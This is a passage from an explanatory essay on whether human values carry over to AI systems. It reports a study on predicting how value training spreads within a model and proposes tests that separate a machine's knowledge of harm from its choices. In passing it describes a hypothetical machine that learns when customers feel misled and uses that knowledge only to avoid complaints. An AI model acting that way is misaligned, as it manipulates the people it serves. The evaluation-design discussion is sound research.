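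The measurements came from 11,188 scenarios in which two values favoured different actions. Suppose a model acts honestly in 40% of the scenarios that involve honesty. If training on fairness raises this rate to 55%, the model has gained 15 of the 60 points it could have gained, for a score of 0.25. If training lowers the rate to 30%, the model has lost 10 of the 40 points it could have lost, for a score of −0.25.

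Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these scores before training. One method compared the written descriptions of the values, on the assumption that training on one value would affect others with similar descriptions. Its predictions correlated with the results at only 0.05. Another method compared the model's internal activity when it gave answers that supported each value and answers that opposed it, and its predictions correlated at 0.45. The highest correlation either method could reach was about 0.89, because both predict that training on fairness affects honesty as much as the reverse, which is not quite true.

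Two values can sound alike to a reader and be nearly unconnected in how a model behaves. Checking only that a model describes fairness as people do would therefore tell us little about what teaching it fairness would change. Comparing internal activity gave much better predictions, but a correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained. The study also relied on a language model to score the actions, and it didn't measure whether the models' values matched people's. It tests whether we can predict how values spread within a model, which is only part of the question of whether human values carry over.

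### From agreement to value transfer

Value transfer means that a value stated in human categories keeps its intended content when a machine expresses it in its own model. A machine can have the right category without caring about it. A con artist needs to know what his victim would consider a fair deal, perhaps better than the victim does, and uses that knowledge to cheat. Similarly, a machine rewarded for getting customers' signatures could learn exactly when customers feel misled and use that knowledge only to avoid complaints.

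A machine that agrees with people on most cases can also disagree with them about contested ones, which it will meet more often than an ordinary person would if it searches hard for profitable plans. And a category inside the machine may have no effect on its choices. Suppose a variable in a shopping assistant identifies harmful products correctly 95% of the time. The assistant may never use that variable and may instead avoid products with a warning label. If nearly all the harmful products in its training had labels, its choices would look the same until it met a harmful product without one.

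Shared categories still have practical advantages. If a machine has a category for poisonous mushrooms, we can teach it to avoid 1,000 kinds by attaching a value to that one category. Without the category, we might have to give a value to each kind separately. We can also check the machine's judgement about a particular mushroom before it acts, and if we have set the value wrongly, one correction applies to every kind.

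Similar categories also make it easier to match a machine's categories to human ones. Ramidi and Scharp describe a simulation in which a program started with the correct pictures for about 21 words. It then matched two new words with two new pictures, using only how each related to the words and pictures it already had. It was right about 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and about 90% of the time when it started with 83 words.

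Liu and colleagues' internal measurements suggest a way to test whether such a variable matters. For each value, they chose the layer of the model where adding the measured pattern of activity changed the model's answers most. The pattern therefore affected the model's behaviour and was not just a label that researchers had attached to it.

### What a good predictive test would measure

In a good test, researchers would use how well a machine's categories match people's to predict what it will do in new cases. They would start with several machines whose categories match to different degrees, teach them all the same value in the same way, and write down their predictions before seeing any results. They would also make predictions from simpler information, such as the machines' past choices or their descriptions of the value. The match between categories matters only if it improves on these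 simpler predictions.

The test cases should include typical ones, contested ones and ones that separate features which used to go together, with a separate score for each group. For contested cases, the machine's agreement with people should be compared with how often two people agree, because it can't match everyone. Some cases should also come from the machine's own search for good options. A machine that judges randomly chosen mushrooms well may still misjudge the ones it finds when it searches for the cheapest.

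A test of whether shared categories carry human values over to a machine should measure the machine's knowledge and its choices separately. Suppose a machine correctly labels 95 of 100 food additives as harmful or harmless but chooses a harmful one whenever it is cheaper. It can recognize harmful additives but doesn't avoid them, so more lessons about harm would not help. If it instead labels only 60 correctly but avoids the ones it labels harmful, better categories might solve the problem.

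Finally, researchers should intervene on the machine's variable, for example by setting it to "harmful" for a harmless additive and checking whether the machine stops choosing that additive. If the machine rejects the additive in 90 of 100 trials, compared with 5 before the change, the variable affects its choices. If it still rejects the additive in only 5 or 6, something else is guiding its choices, however well the variable matches the human category. The change should not affect unrelated choices, such as packaging colour.
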